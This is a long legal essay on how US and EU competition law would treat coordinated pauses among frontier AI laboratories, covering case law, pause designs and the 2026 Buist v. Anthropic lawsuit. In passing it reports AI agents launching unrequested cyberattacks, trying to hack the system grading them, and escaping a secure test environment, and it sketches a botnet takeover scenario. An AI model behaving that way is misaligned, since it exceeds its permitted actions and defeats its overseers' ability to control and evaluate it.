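The Supreme Court came closest to judging a safety pact between competitors in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers, in a profession that designed bridges, airports and factories. Its code of ethics had forbidden competitive bidding since 1964. Until a client had chosen an engineer, members could not give any figure, in dollars or days of work, that would let the client compare prices. Clients had to choose on reputation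 and negotiate the fee afterwards. If a client insisted on a bid, the engineer had to try to dissuade them, and withdraw if that failed.

The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted the facts and argued that the ban protected the public. It said that careful design takes time and money, so an engineer who had to offer the lowest price would skimp on the work, making some structures wasteful and others dangerous. The trial court made no finding on whether this happened in practice, because it thought the ban was illegal either way. The Supreme Court agreed that no such finding was needed.

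Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the Court that the rule of reason, despite its name, allows judges to consider only how a restraint affects competition. The ban could stop engineers from skimping only if it kept fees up, so by defending it on that ground the Society was in effect admitting that it had suppressed price competition and asking the Court to approve. Stevens called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, and judges could not reopen that decision one industry at a time.

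The risk to life did not change the Court's decision. Stevens pointed out that cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can also cause serious harm, and that an exception for dangerous products would amount to repealing the Act. An industry that considers itself unsuited to competition should ask Congress for an exemption. Congress has exempted farm cooperatives and insurers from parts of the law. The Court also upheld an order that stopped the Society from officially calling competitive bidding unethical, though Chief Justice Warren Burger dissented from that part on free-speech grounds. The Society then deleted the ban from its code, according to the history of the case on its website.

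A pause that laboratories defend by saying racing is dangerous looks very much like the engineers' ban. The laboratories could answer that a bad model might kill millions of people, most of whom never bought anything from them, while a bad bridge kills dozens. Felstead sees some merit in this and thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. But Stevens's list of dangerous products already covered harm to "the public at large". His main reason was that Congress should decide such questions, and higher stakes, if anything, strengthen the case against leaving them to the companies.

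The decision has limits. The engineers' ban covered both simple and complicated projects and withheld prices even from expert clients. The appeals court had left the Society free to propose a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. In a footnote, Stevens noted that courts had upheld safety-related marketing limits that did not harm competition and were ancillary to protecting the public. The case he cited concerned a maker of hair products that restricted resale by its own distributors, so it is weak support for an agreement between competitors.

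Justices Harry Blackmun and William Rehnquist agreed that the ban was illegal but did not want to rule out every justification other than increased competition. Blackmun pointed out that a medical association's minimum standards of competence may be worth having even if they reduce the number of doctors. A laboratory's lawyers would quote this opinion, but it was a minority view. In 1986 the full Court rejected a similar argument from Indiana dentists, who said their joint refusal to send X-rays to insurers protected the quality of care.

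### Can a pause serve competition?

Since safety alone is probably not a defence, the laboratories would have to argue that their pact makes the market work better, perhaps by making possible a product that could not otherwise exist. In *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979), thousands of composers had pooled their songs and sold broadcasters a licence for all of them at one fee. This was literally price fixing, but the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule, partly because no composer could have offered such a licence alone. Sports leagues get similar treatment because a football match needs two teams that have agreed on the rules.

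The analogy with AI is weak because a single laboratory can build and sell a model without anyone's agreement, as several do. The composers also remained free to license their own songs separately, whereas a pause works only if its members give up that kind of freedom. The *NCAA* case also shows that avoiding the per se rule may not be enough for an agreement to be upheld. The Court accepted that college football needs some common rules, but it struck down the association's limits on televised games because the sport did not need them.

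A more promising argument is that a pact would make AI products trustworthy. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a model is safe, so a careful laboratory may struggle to charge more for a safer one. If every laboratory promised to withhold any model that failed an agreed test, buyers could trust whatever reached the market and might buy more. The Supreme Court took a related argument seriously in *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). It held that limits on dentists' advertising might help patients who could not judge quality, and that a court had to look at the evidence before condemning the limits.

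The argument that a pause protects buyers' trust is weakened by a less restrictive alternative. The laboratories could publish the test results, which would inform customers without taking any product away from them. The laboratories would reply that customers give too little weight to harm that falls on other people. A hospital cares whether a model leaks its patients' records, but it loses no business if a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen. This is a good reason to pause, but it is a weak defense under the rule of reason because it concedes that the market would supply the dangerous product even to well-informed buyers. Buyers' trust counts as a competitive benefit, but protecting it does not address most of the danger that makes a pause worth considering.

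A third version of the argument is that a pause now would mean more AI later, because one disaster could lead governments to shut down the whole industry. Courts have occasionally accepted a temporary loss of competition for a longer-term gain. Stevens approved of an English case from 1711 in which the seller of a bakery had promised not to compete with the buyer in one area for a fixed number of years. The promise removed a competitor for a while, but it supported a real sale, and bakeries would be hard to sell without such promises. An AI pause could resemble that promise if it was short and served a joint project. For example, participants could agree that none of them will release a model during the 30 days in which the others are testing it. The prospect of a future government ban is much more speculative, and Stevens rejected the general claim that some industries do better without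 competition.

### Carmakers and smog

In January 1969 the US Justice Department brought an antitrust case against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over an alleged agreement to delay a safety technology. It accused them of "hindering and delaying" pollution-control devices as far back as 1953, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*. The federal government had itself encouraged the carmakers to work together on such devices.

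The suit alleged a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, developing, manufacturing and installing the equipment, and in buying patents from others, according to the court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile*, reproduced by vLex. A joint research programme could easily have had that effect. If each company must share its inventions with the others, none gains an advantage by inventing. Until one company fits a device, regulators also have no working example to show that the others could fit it.

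The parties settled after eight months of negotiation, so the court never ruled on whether the carmakers had broken the law. The settlement barred them from sharing confidential emission-control technology and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators on safety and emission standards, according to a summary in ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981). In Hall Approved's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, the judge was sceptical of private plaintiffs who sued over the same conduct, observing that they relied on a 1955 patent-sharing agreement and "somewhat undefined" acts of delay, and were not trying to prove any specific delay.

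Prosecutors objected to the carmakers' agreement because it allegedly kept a safety device off the road, whereas an AI pause would keep a possibly dangerous product off the market. But the Justice Department treated an agreement about research as a matter for section 1, so laboratories cannot assume that a pact falls outside the section just because it does not cover sales. The case also shows how cooperation on safety can go wrong. If laboratories agreed that none would adopt a costly safeguard until all were ready, they could call the agreement a common standard, but it would delay the safeguard until the slowest laboratory was ready.

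### Coal, climate pledges and inferred agreements

A current case over climate commitments shows how a plaintiff might try to prove an agreement that nobody signed. In November 2024, Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard, three asset managers with large stakes in US coal producers. The states alleged that the three had jointly used their shares to press the producers into mining less coal, and that this raised prices. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* (2024) summarises the filings and rulings.

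In August 2025, a federal judge in Texas refused to dismiss the antitrust claims. The companies had joined the same climate initiatives at around the same time, which the judge treated as parallel conduct. Parallel conduct is not enough by itself, so he looked for further signs of an agreement and accepted the companies' "shared moral imperative to combat climate change" as one. Cleary Gottlieb's *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, adds that the judge relied on parallel public commitments and similar votes at shareholder meetings.

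The ruling was less damning than it sounds, because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. ESG Today reported that the judge conceded that the states had no direct evidence of a conspiracy, that the circumstantial case was "a close call", and that they might never prove it.

Vanguard settled in February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay $29.5 million, to stop for five years urging companies to cut carbon emissions, and to stay out of organisations that require their members to pursue climate objectives. BlackRock and State Street are still contesting the case. According to Claims Journal (2026), the three companies had told the court that there was no evidence they coordinated their decisions and that joining the climate groups had not committed them to any policy. BlackRock attributes the fall in coal production to falling demand. In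 May 2026 the two remaining defendants were asking the judge to throw out the claims based on electricity prices (Law360, *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*). In late November the Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on the request.

Frontier laboratories have made similar public commitments and said that they share a moral concern. If several of them sign a statement that racing is reckless and then slow down within a few weeks of each other, a plaintiff could cite the Texas ruling almost word for word. The laboratories would be in a worse position in one respect, because they would be limiting their own products, whereas the asset managers allegedly worked through the coal companies they partly owned. They also could not count on federal support. The Justice Department and the FTC backed the states' case, which the Texas Attorney General welcomed in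 *Trump Administration Supports Attorney General Ken Paxton’s Lawsuit Against BlackRock, State Street*.

Two other energy cases suggest that private plaintiffs would find it harder to sue over a delayed technology than over a cut in ordinary production. In September 2026, a court dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had colluded to delay the move to clean energy. *Court Nixes Michigan’s Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the court was not convinced the alleged conspiracy had directly caused consumers to overpay. By contrast, Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims* reports that a federal judge in New Mexico allowed the core of a suit against shale producers to go ahead. That suit accuses them of slowing oil production to raise prices.

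An economist can estimate what oil buyers would have paid without the slowdown because oil has a market price, but a model that nobody trained has no price, and its abilities can only be guessed. AI customers could try to show that they paid more for existing models because better ones did not arrive, but they would face some of Michigan's difficulties. The federal government would avoid those difficulties because it can ask a court to stop an illegal agreement without proving that any customer lost money.

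### Four designs for a pause

The legal risk of a pause depends heavily on its design. The table compares four versions.

| Design | What the laboratories promise | Main antitrust problem | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended halt | Nobody trains a stronger model until all agree to resume | A direct limit on output with no end date | Highest |
| Pause after a failed test | All stop similar work when one model fails | One company's failure holds back its rivals' products | High, but more defensible with an independent auditor |
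| Conditional public promise | Each says it would pause if others verifiably did | Replies and verification may add up to an agreement | Low for a lone statement, rising as rivals respond |
| Pause ordered by government | Nothing, because the law requires the pause | None for companies that only obey | Very low |

An open-ended halt is the simplest design and the hardest to defend. It is not tied to any particular danger, and any member could prolong it by refusing to resume, perhaps because its current model was selling well. A court would probably treat the agreement as a naked restraint and apply the per se rule.

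Developers can tie a pause to evidence by pausing when a model fails a test. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed such a scheme, called coordinated pausing, which Felstead describes in detail. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar ones. Other developers receive a warning and pause work on their own similar models. Researchers then study the capability and put safeguards in place, and nobody publishes related research during the pause. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

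Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract with each other, sign separate contracts with a shared auditor, or obey a law. Felstead sees little antitrust risk in the voluntary version and a considerable risk of per se treatment in the contract between developers. He finds the auditor version easier to defend, especially if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion, but he notes that one company's failed test would still suppress another's output.

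Separate contracts would still amount to an agreement among the laboratories if each signed because the others were signing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices. The Supreme Court upheld a finding that the distributors had conspired, although nobody proved that they had discussed the request with each other.

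Suppose laboratory A's model fails a test in May by giving useful help with a pathogen. Under the full scheme, laboratory B must stop work on a similar, untested model, so B's customers lose a product because of a fault in A's. Each laboratory could instead promise only to withhold its own model if that model failed. If B's model is similar, it should fail too when B tests it, and the public would get much of the same protection. This narrower agreement would look more like a product standard, though it would still be an agreement between rivals that could keep products off the market. It would also do less to slow development, because B could keep training until its own test was due.

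A company can try to solve the game without a contract by making a conditional public promise. If B believes that A will copy whatever B does, B can no longer expect to race while A pauses. Its options are a joint pause worth 3 and a joint race worth 2, so it pauses. Anthropic made a cautious promise of this kind in 2026, when it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. The word "expect" commits the company to little, which makes the statement easier to defend legally but weakens its effect on rivals.

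Such a promise does not violate section 1 while no competitor accepts it, but the FTC can challenge an unaccepted offer under its own statute. In 2006 it brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had set out terms on an investor call for ending a price war with the company's only rival. The rival never accepted, but the FTC treated the remarks as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled. An invitation to pause dangerous research is more sympathetic than one to raise prices, but its legal form is similar. Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown drew a lawsuit within a week.

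Verification makes the problem harder because a developer will not copy a rival's pause unless it can check that the rival has stopped. Checking means learning about the rival's training runs and chip use, which are among the most sensitive facts competitors can exchange. More generally, Felstead warns that the commitments, notices, checks and penalties that could make a pause effective would also establish an agreement and its terms.

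OpenAI's charter contains an older promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that OpenAI could stop competing without the rival's agreement, but could hardly assist the rival without it. The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", which could therefore turn a lawful decision into an unlawful restraint.

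A pause ordered by government avoids the antitrust problem, and laboratories may lobby together for a law that requires one. The court order against the engineers' society did not stop it from lobbying, as the government told the Supreme Court. But a government order to pause must have legal force. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to prop up petrol prices and gone along with it. The Supreme Court held that this gave the companies no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the officials to approve the scheme. If an official merely telephoned the leading laboratories and asked them all to stop training, the laboratories would take a similar risk by agreeing among themselves to do so.

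## The 2026 slowdown proposals and the Buist lawsuit

Dario Amodei publicly proposed a slowdown among AI laboratories on 12 September 2026. Six days later, four subscribers sued the laboratories. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, could produce the first US ruling on whether AI laboratories broke antitrust law by answering one another's public calls to slow down.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because laboratories were using AI to build the next generation, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar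 faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. In the first, each company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, employee-level access. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without making an agreement with a competitor. Antitrust problems could still arise later. For example, if the same evaluators worked inside two rival laboratories, they would have to avoid carrying training plans from one to the other.

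In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The limits carry more legal risk than the standards because they are much closer to an agreement to restrict output. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In the third step, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act would not ordinarily apply to an agreement between governments.

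Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant that no company would fall behind by being careful. A plaintiff's lawyer could read the phrase as a promise that no company would lose customers by improving its products more slowly.

The essay raised the antitrust problem directly. Amodei wanted the US government to mediate between the laboratories or at least make their discussions possible. The government would not have to take part in the discussions, but it would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

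### How the rivals replied

Three rivals responded favourably on the day the essay appeared: Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI; Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI; and Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind. Two days later, Stan reports, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

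Altman's exact words matter because the plaintiffs treat them as evidence of intent. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but said OpenAI could start "the work of providing this confidence" without an exemption or new legislation. Altman thereby committed OpenAI to some kind of safety work but did not mention slower development, although a jury might think his meaning was clear from the essay he was answering.

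### What the subscribers allege

The plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. According to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, the plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They want to represent every other paid subscriber to those services in the country, and ask for treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

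The plaintiffs allege a horizontal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, which they say would make paid subscriptions less valuable. They describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The table lists the main events they rely on and an answer the companies could give to each.

| Date in 2026 | Event | How the plaintiffs use it | Possible answer |
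|---|---|---|---|
| July | Senior staff at several laboratories sign a statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" | Coordination began before September | The signatories were asking the government to support a global effort |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay | Offer | He wrote that some of the coordination would need government support |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis respond | Acceptance | People can agree about a danger without promising to slow down |
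| 14 September | Altman says OpenAI will not wait for an exemption | Intent to go ahead despite the legal risk | He did not mention a slower pace |
| 15 September | Lehane confirms several weeks of joint work | Confirmation | Rivals can lawfully work together on safety |

The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei would not have asked for a waiver unless he understood that he was proposing coordination between competitors. No waiver exists, Congress has passed no exemption, and no agency ordered the companies to act, so the plaintiffs say the companies went ahead knowing the risk.

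This argument is weaker than it looks. A careful company asks whether a plan is legal before carrying it out, and a request for permission suggests that at least part of the plan has not started. Intent also matters less in a civil case than in a criminal one. To win, subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement. They do not have to show that the companies meant to break the law, and proof of guilty knowledge would not be enough by itself.

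The complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. The law largely protects such requests, even when competitors make them together.

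*The Buist lawsuit credibly argues* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) contains a commentary on the case by an AI model, ChatGPT-5.6. The commentary lists further allegations, including that a working group between laboratories had met since July and that OpenAI had approached members of Congress about whether a slowdown would be legal. It is not a legal authority, but it usefully notes that the public evidence ties SpaceXAI to the private talks less closely than it ties the other three defendants.

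### Agreement or parallel conduct

The plaintiffs must first persuade a judge that an agreement is plausible. The Supreme Court set that test in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone and internet subscribers sued regional phone companies. Each company had stayed out of the others' territories, although the law by then allowed it to compete there, and had resisted newcomers in its own. The subscribers inferred a conspiracy from this conduct. They also quoted the chief executive of Qwest, one of the companies, who had said that competing in another company's territory might make quick money but would not be right.

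The Court dismissed the case by seven votes to two. Companies that had developed as local monopolies could each have decided independently to stay in their own territories. Parallel conduct is not enough to sustain a claim if independent decisions would explain it equally well, and adding the word "agreement" to the complaint does not change that. The Court was also concerned that the cost of discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents, can push innocent companies into settling.

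The *Buist* plaintiffs have more evidence than the subscribers in *Twombly* did. The Qwest remark described one executive's attitude, whereas Amodei invited his competitors to coordinate. Three of them replied publicly within a day, and OpenAI confirmed that private discussions were already under way.

Courts also look for "plus factors", facts that make independent decisions a less likely explanation. One is conduct that would hurt a company if it acted alone. The July statement may help the plaintiffs establish this factor. If competition would hurt a laboratory that slowed down alone, a laboratory that slowed down anyway may have known that its rivals would do the same. The plaintiffs would still need evidence that the laboratories did slow down, and six days was very little time for any to appear.

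The AI companies' best reply is that discussing a problem is different from agreeing to restrict products. In 2015 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of a suit against guitar makers that had adopted similar pricing policies over several years and attended the same trade meetings. The court found that attending meetings where competitors exchanged information and promoted strategies was not enough to suggest an illegal agreement. The AI companies could say that their private discussions concerned test methods and incident reports.

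An older suit by airline passengers against AirTran and Delta is closer to *Buist* because it centered on public remarks. In October 2008 AirTran's chief executive told investors that the airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but had held back because Delta, its larger rival in Atlanta, did not charge. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran followed within days. A judge allowed the suit to proceed in 2010. In 2017, after discovery, the court ruled for the airlines without a trial because the evidence did not rule out that they had acted independently.

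*Buist* could easily go the same way. The complaint seems to have a reasonable chance of surviving a first challenge, at least against Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The public statements alone would probably not win at trial, so evidence from discovery would matter more. An email that set a common limit on training would greatly strengthen the plaintiffs' case, while notes showing that engineers had compared only test results would badly weaken it.

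Public evidence of a slowdown is also ambiguous. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time after its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. The plaintiffs could present the pause as part of the alleged agreement, but such an escape would also give OpenAI an obvious reason to stop training on its own.

### What exactly did the companies agree to restrain?

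Even if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, they must also show that it restrained competition. They argue that competitors cannot agree that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce" without harming consumers. The companies would presumably ask how much slower, for which models and until when. None of the public statements sets a limit on the pace of development that a company could follow or break.

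The plaintiffs can fairly answer that an agreement to slow down could be illegal even without a timetable, because courts have long treated an agreement to raise prices as price fixing even if the companies never chose an exact price. But the vaguer the alleged promise, the harder it is to distinguish from a shared opinion that AI is moving too fast.

The agreement's content would also influence which legal test the court applied. A limit on the pace of improvement would risk the per se rule, but shared safety tests probably would not. Under either legal test, the laboratories would face the Supreme Court's ruling in the engineers' case.

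Amodei's own writing would help the plaintiffs under the rule of reason, where they could point to a less restrictive way to achieve the same benefit. He has long argued for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. His second essay gives an example from recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. The plaintiffs similarly claim that a competitive market allows for responsibility as well as progress.

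The laboratories could reply that Amodei also considers the race to the bottom very real. He sees a tension in his own approach, because a company influences its rivals most when it leads, but staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Competition might therefore spread a useful safety test without slowing anyone down.

### What the subscribers may have lost

The alleged harm is unusual because the plaintiffs do not need to show that subscription prices rose. Someone who pays $20 a month for Claude gets the current model and may also expect better ones later. If competitors agree to improve their models more slowly, the subscriber gets less for the same price.

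The theory of harm is sensible, but the plaintiffs sued so early that they may have trouble proving a loss. If slower progress made a $20 monthly subscription worth 5% less, or $1 a month, each subscriber would have lost about 20 cents in the six days between Amodei's essay and the lawsuit. If the effect lasted a year, 10 million subscribers would lose $120 million, and treble damages would come to $360 million. That is enough to worry the companies, but the 5% is hypothetical, and the plaintiffs would need an expert to estimate the real figure.

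They would also have to separate the effects of an agreement from those of independent decisions, because they accept that each company is free to slow down on its own. According to Huamani, they argue that the law forbids only the "shortcut" of agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". If a model arrived ten weeks late, but its developer would have spent six of those weeks on extra safety work without an agreement, only the other four weeks could count towards damages.

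The concession still helps the plaintiffs rebut the objection that they want a court to force companies to release dangerous models, and it keeps their claim within section 1. But it also gives the companies a clear defence if their records show that each set its own schedule.

An injunction would be easier to justify than damages, since a plaintiff can ask for one based on a threatened loss. But it might help subscribers little, because even if a judge forbade the companies to agree on the pace of development, each could decide independently to continue slowly. An order worded too broadly might also discourage the companies from warning one another about flaws in their models.

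### Where the case stands

By early December 2026, no ruling in *Buist* (No. 3:26-cv-10693) had been publicly reported, so the plaintiffs' claims remained allegations. Representatives of the four companies did not immediately respond when Huamani asked for comment the day after the filing.

The companies would naturally start by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint under *Twombly*. A defendant normally has 21 days to respond after receiving the complaint, or 60 days from the plaintiffs' request if it agrees to waive formal delivery, though parties in large cases often agree to more time. If the judge dismissed the complaint because it contained too few facts, the plaintiffs would probably be allowed to revise it. A refusal to dismiss it would not mean that the companies had conspired.

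### The delay that Anthropic chose alone

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller-scale research continued.

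Amodei's second essay puts more weight on legislation than his first. In September, the second step of his plan was for companies to coordinate on standards and limits. In November, he described the same step as democratic governments and industry working together to govern the pace of AI. He also outlined a possible law with five parts. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and control the pace of frontier development more generally. The lawsuit may have influenced the new wording, but Amodei had asked for government help from the start.

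Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic can follow Amodei's principles on its own, and it says it has begun to do so. It has started working with embedded evaluators. Amodei notes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

The *Buist* plaintiffs could still try to add the November delay to their complaint as evidence that Anthropic was carrying out an earlier agreement. Anthropic's description of the delay as unilateral would not settle the matter, because a member of a conspiracy could say the same. The plaintiffs would need to connect the delay to the other companies, for example through a promise from OpenAI to delay its own model in return. Without that connection, they would be challenging a unilateral decision of the kind they say they accept.

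The delay may have very little effect on the danger that worries Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If the delay lasts six weeks, that is one day gained for every 14 to 21 days Anthropic waits. The estimate depends on a model of how AI research will progress, so its precision is doubtful. But a small effect is plausible when Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research and its competitors remain free to train.

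## How European law treats safety agreements between competitors

A safety agreement that survived a US lawsuit could still breach Article 101 of the EU treaty, which applies to laboratories that sell their models in the EU. An agreement that breaches the article is void, so the laboratories could not enforce it against one another.

Suppose three laboratories sign a modest agreement. Before any of them releases a model, independent biologists measure how much the model helps untrained people plan the production of a dangerous virus. If the help exceeds an agreed limit, the laboratory may not release the model until it passes. Each laboratory still decides alone what to train, what to charge and when to release a model that has passed.

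### Object or effect

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements whose object or effect is to restrict competition. An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is harmful by its nature, so the authority does not have to prove any effect on the market. Hua and Belfield give price fixing, limits on output and payments to delay a competing product as examples. The category resembles the US per se rule, except that the companies can still claim an exemption under Article 101(3), which they rarely get in practice.

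The authority looks at the agreement's content, aims, and legal and economic context. A rule against releasing certain models looks like a limit on output, and the treaty also lists limits on technical development. But the laboratories could point out that the rule lets them build any model and sell it once its safeguards work.

Guidelines that the European Commission adopted in 2023 might help AI companies that make safety agreements with competitors. The companies can show that their agreement mainly pursues a "sustainability objective". If this raises reasonable doubt about whether the agreement is harmful by nature, the authority must examine its effects. The Commission defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights and resilient infrastructure, and its list is open-ended. Protection from engineered viruses could plausibly qualify, although the definition does not mention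 it. Companies cannot rely on this argument if they use the objective to hide an agreement to limit output or innovation, so it would be much less useful for defending a general pause in AI development.

An effects analysis compares the market with how it would have been without the agreement. If all three laboratories would have withheld a failing model anyway, the agreement does little to restrict competition or improve safety. It prevents harm only if at least one laboratory would otherwise have released the model, and in that case customers lose a product.

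The guidelines also place some agreements outside Article 101. Companies may agree to comply with a binding international treaty that a government has failed to enforce, as long as the treaty's requirements are precise enough. The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing biological weapons, but it is probably too general to qualify because it binds states and contains no rule about AI models. A future treaty with a specific limit on AI models could qualify.

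### The four conditions for an exemption

If the agreement does restrict competition, the laboratories must prove that it meets all four conditions of Article 101(3).

The agreement must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. According to Hua and Belfield, companies have to show how likely each benefit is, how large it would be, and how the agreement would produce it. That is difficult when the benefit is preventing a catastrophe that has never happened. The laboratories would have a better case if they pooled their biologists and built a test that none could have built alone, because the Commission expects more benefits from agreements that combine different skills than from agreements only to hold something back.

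The restriction must also be indispensable. The laboratories would argue that if one company withholds a model on its own, it loses customers to a rival that releases a similar one, and the public is no safer. The Commission could answer that the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and that private agreements may be unnecessary where regulation deals with a problem. The laboratories would then need to identify a gap in the Act, such as the lack of a single safety threshold that applies to all of them.

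The parties would probably find it easiest to show that the agreement does not eliminate competition, because they would still compete over prices, features and every model that passes.

The hardest condition to meet is that consumers must receive a fair share of the benefit. In the guidelines, "consumers" are the companies' customers and later buyers, and the benefits must at least make up for what they lose. Suppose the laboratories have 50 million customers in the EU, and each loses €30 of usefulness when a model is delayed, or €1.5 billion in total. Suppose the delay also reduces the expected damage from an engineered virus by €9 billion, spread evenly over 450 million people. The total benefit is six times the total loss, but each customer gains only €20 and loses €30, so the agreement fails the condition.

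The Commission accepts "collective benefits", which reach society as a whole, but it counts only the part that customers receive. For example, drivers who buy cleaner fuel also breathe cleaner air, but people in Europe who buy sustainably grown cotton get little from cleaner water near the fields, because they live elsewhere. In *Revised draft Horizontal Guidelines on Sustainability Agreements*, a response written with the environmental charity ClientEarth, Holmes (2022) welcomed the recognition of such benefits.

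AI customers are more like the drivers than the cotton buyers because a pandemic would affect them too, but most of the people it would affect are not customers. The agreement would pass if it prevented €18 billion of expected damage, because each customer would then gain €40. It could also pass with the original gain of €20, because the Commission counts what customers would willingly pay for a benefit to other people. If a reliable survey showed that each would pay €10 to know that their subscription did not support a model that could help kill strangers, the total would be €30, which is just enough. The result would then depend on the survey and a disputed estimate of risk.

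### Rules that serve a public interest

The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes allowed restrictive rules without applying the four conditions. In *Wouters* (2002), the Dutch bar had forbidden lawyers to form partnerships with accountants. The Court accepted that this reduced competition, but held that the bar could reasonably consider the ban necessary for the proper practice of law, which requires lawyers to be independent and keep their clients' secrets. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), two long-distance swimmers challenged their suspensions for doping. The Court held that anti-doping rules could fall outside the prohibition because they are necessary for fair sport, as long as the rules and penalties were proportionate.

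This doctrine would help laboratories, because they could defend a rule by its public purpose without having to show that their own customers benefited overall. But the Dutch bar had a legal mandate to regulate lawyers, which three competitors writing a rule for themselves do not have. Hua and Belfield noted in 2021 that the public-law character of the bar's rule set the case apart from an agreement between AI companies.

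The Court then narrowed the doctrine in *European Superleague Company* (December 2023). Football's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, required organisers of new competitions to obtain their approval, but had no clear and objective criteria for giving it. They also threatened to punish clubs and players who joined an unapproved competition. The Court ruled that the *Wouters* doctrine does not apply to an agreement whose object is to restrict competition. Such an agreement is lawful only if it satisfies Article 101(3).

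The ruling came six months after the Commission's guidelines, which cite *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* without this limit. The doctrine could no longer justify a coordinated slowdown that the Commission classed as a restriction by object. It might still justify the bioweapons rule if that rule restricted competition only by effect, especially if an independent professional body issued it.

### The carmakers that agreed not to clean better

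The closest European precedent for an agreement on technology concerns diesel exhaust. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, sold cars that sprayed a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. Using more AdBlue can remove more of these gases, but it empties the AdBlue tank sooner.

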